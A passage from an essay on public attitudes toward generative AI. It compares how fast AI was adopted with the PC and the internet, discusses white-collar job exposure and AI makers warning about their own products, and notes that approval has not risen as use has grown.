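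Generative AI had reached 39.6% of working-age adults after two years. The internet had reached about 20% of Americans after two years, and the PC about 20% of working-age adults after three. Nearly all of generative AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work, which was 34% for generative AI and 5% for the PC. Use at work was almost the same, at 27% for generative AI after two years and 25% for the PC after three.

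These comparisons aren't exact. The 1984 survey covered computer use "at home", while Bick's team asked about any use outside the job, which includes using a phone on the bus. The government survey also counted any computer used at work, including office terminals unrelated to the IBM PC, so it overstates how quickly people adopted the PC.

The start dates matter too, and the researchers chose them partly by asking ChatGPT. They note that the PC would look slower if the clock started in 1977, when Apple and others were already selling popular models. Generative AI would also look slower if the clock started in 2020, when OpenAI first offered its GPT-3 text generator to outside developers. It would then have taken four years to reach 40%. The internet had reached about 36% after four years, assuming steady growth between the figures for its second and seventh years.

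That earlier date is hard to defend as the start of a mass market, so the claim of record speed still holds. The speed is easy to explain, because ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned, while a PC was expensive and the internet needed a modem and a subscription. Bick and colleagues point out that similar adoption at work doesn't mean similar benefits, given the difference in cost. When *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* appeared in Management Science, its estimate for late 2024 had risen to 45%, and it put adoption at work ahead of the PC's.

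AI use has continued to spread. The share of Americans who said they never used AI tools fell from 26% in November 2025 to 17% five months later, according to Ipsos surveys cited by Kelley and colleagues. The speed of this spread may matter to the backlash because it leaves people less time to adjust. The weavers' trade took a generation to disappear, while schools had about one summer between ChatGPT's release and the first full school year with it. No survey has measured whether this speed makes people more hostile.

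### White-collar workers first

Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, gives the common view that earlier automation started with farm and factory work, while AI will probably hit white-collar jobs first. Warnings about white-collar jobs go back at least to 1950, when Wiener wrote that the machine "plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor". Hern (2013), in *The new industrial revolution*, described software that threatened paralegals, financial journalists and traders, and suggested that the threat to middle-class jobs might explain some of the fear.

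Like generative AI, computers entered the economy through office work. In 1984, about 42% of workers with a bachelor's degree used a computer for their job, compared with 20% of workers without a degree. For generative AI in 2024, the figures were 36% and 18%. The clearest difference between the two technologies was by sex. Women were more likely than men to use computers at work (30% to 22%) because so many women were secretaries, while men were more likely to use generative AI (29% to 24%).

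Generative AI seems to differ from earlier technologies in threatening office workers' jobs first, and office workers may also be the first to lose them. If AI caused the drop in employment among young workers in exposed occupations, entry-level office workers are in a position similar to that of home weavers in 1815. But this can't explain AI's general unpopularity, because opposition is at least as strong among people whose jobs it threatens less.

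### Makers who warn against their own product

The people selling earlier technologies tended to play down their dangers. Norbert Wiener and Herbert Simon helped create the science behind automation, but neither was selling machines. The American Interest notes that entrepreneurs and technologists were "little heard-from" in the debate over automation, because the new machines came from staid corporations such as IBM. John Diebold, a consultant known as the chief evangelist of automation, came closest to being a salesman. He did not deny that automation would put people out of work, but he mocked the idea that computers would quickly sweep through the whole economy. The nuclear and GM industries insisted that their products were safe.

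Scientists have warned about the dangers of their own work before. Physicists who had built the atomic bomb campaigned to control it. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some kinds of genetic engineering until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at a conference the next year. These researchers' work had no customers yet, whereas the heads of AI companies have warned of mass unemployment and human extinction while selling subscriptions.

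Nuclear power and GM food became unpopular even though their makers only reassured the public, so people can turn against a technology without hearing about its dangers from the seller. AI companies' warnings therefore did not necessarily cause the backlash against generative AI.

### Approval that does not rise with use

The use of chatbots has grown by about half since 2024, while public opinion of AI has stayed flat or worsened. Earlier technologies followed a similar pattern, though some commentators treat it as peculiar to AI. Opinion of GM food worsened as it became nearly universal, and opinion of the internet slipped among its users. By the time most adults said social media was bad for the country, most had joined it. By 2014, Pew's internet surveys already showed the gap between "good for me" and "bad for society" that pollsters now find with AI.

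AI is more unusual in how little goodwill it had to begin with. About half of Americans favored building more nuclear plants in 1976, and fewer than a third were against. Most thought computers made life better in 1971, and three-quarters of internet users thought the internet was good for society in 2014. But concern about AI already exceeded excitement by 19 points in 2021, before chatbots were widely known. Part of that gap probably came from the fear of automation that Pew had recorded in 2017.

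Even this comparison is uncertain, because the polls measured different things. People asked whether computers make life better are likely to think about what they already have, while those asked whether they are "more concerned than excited" are likely to think about what is coming. If a 1971 poll had asked Americans whether they were more concerned or more excited about computers, the 54% who thought computers were dehumanizing society might have answered much as people do about AI today.
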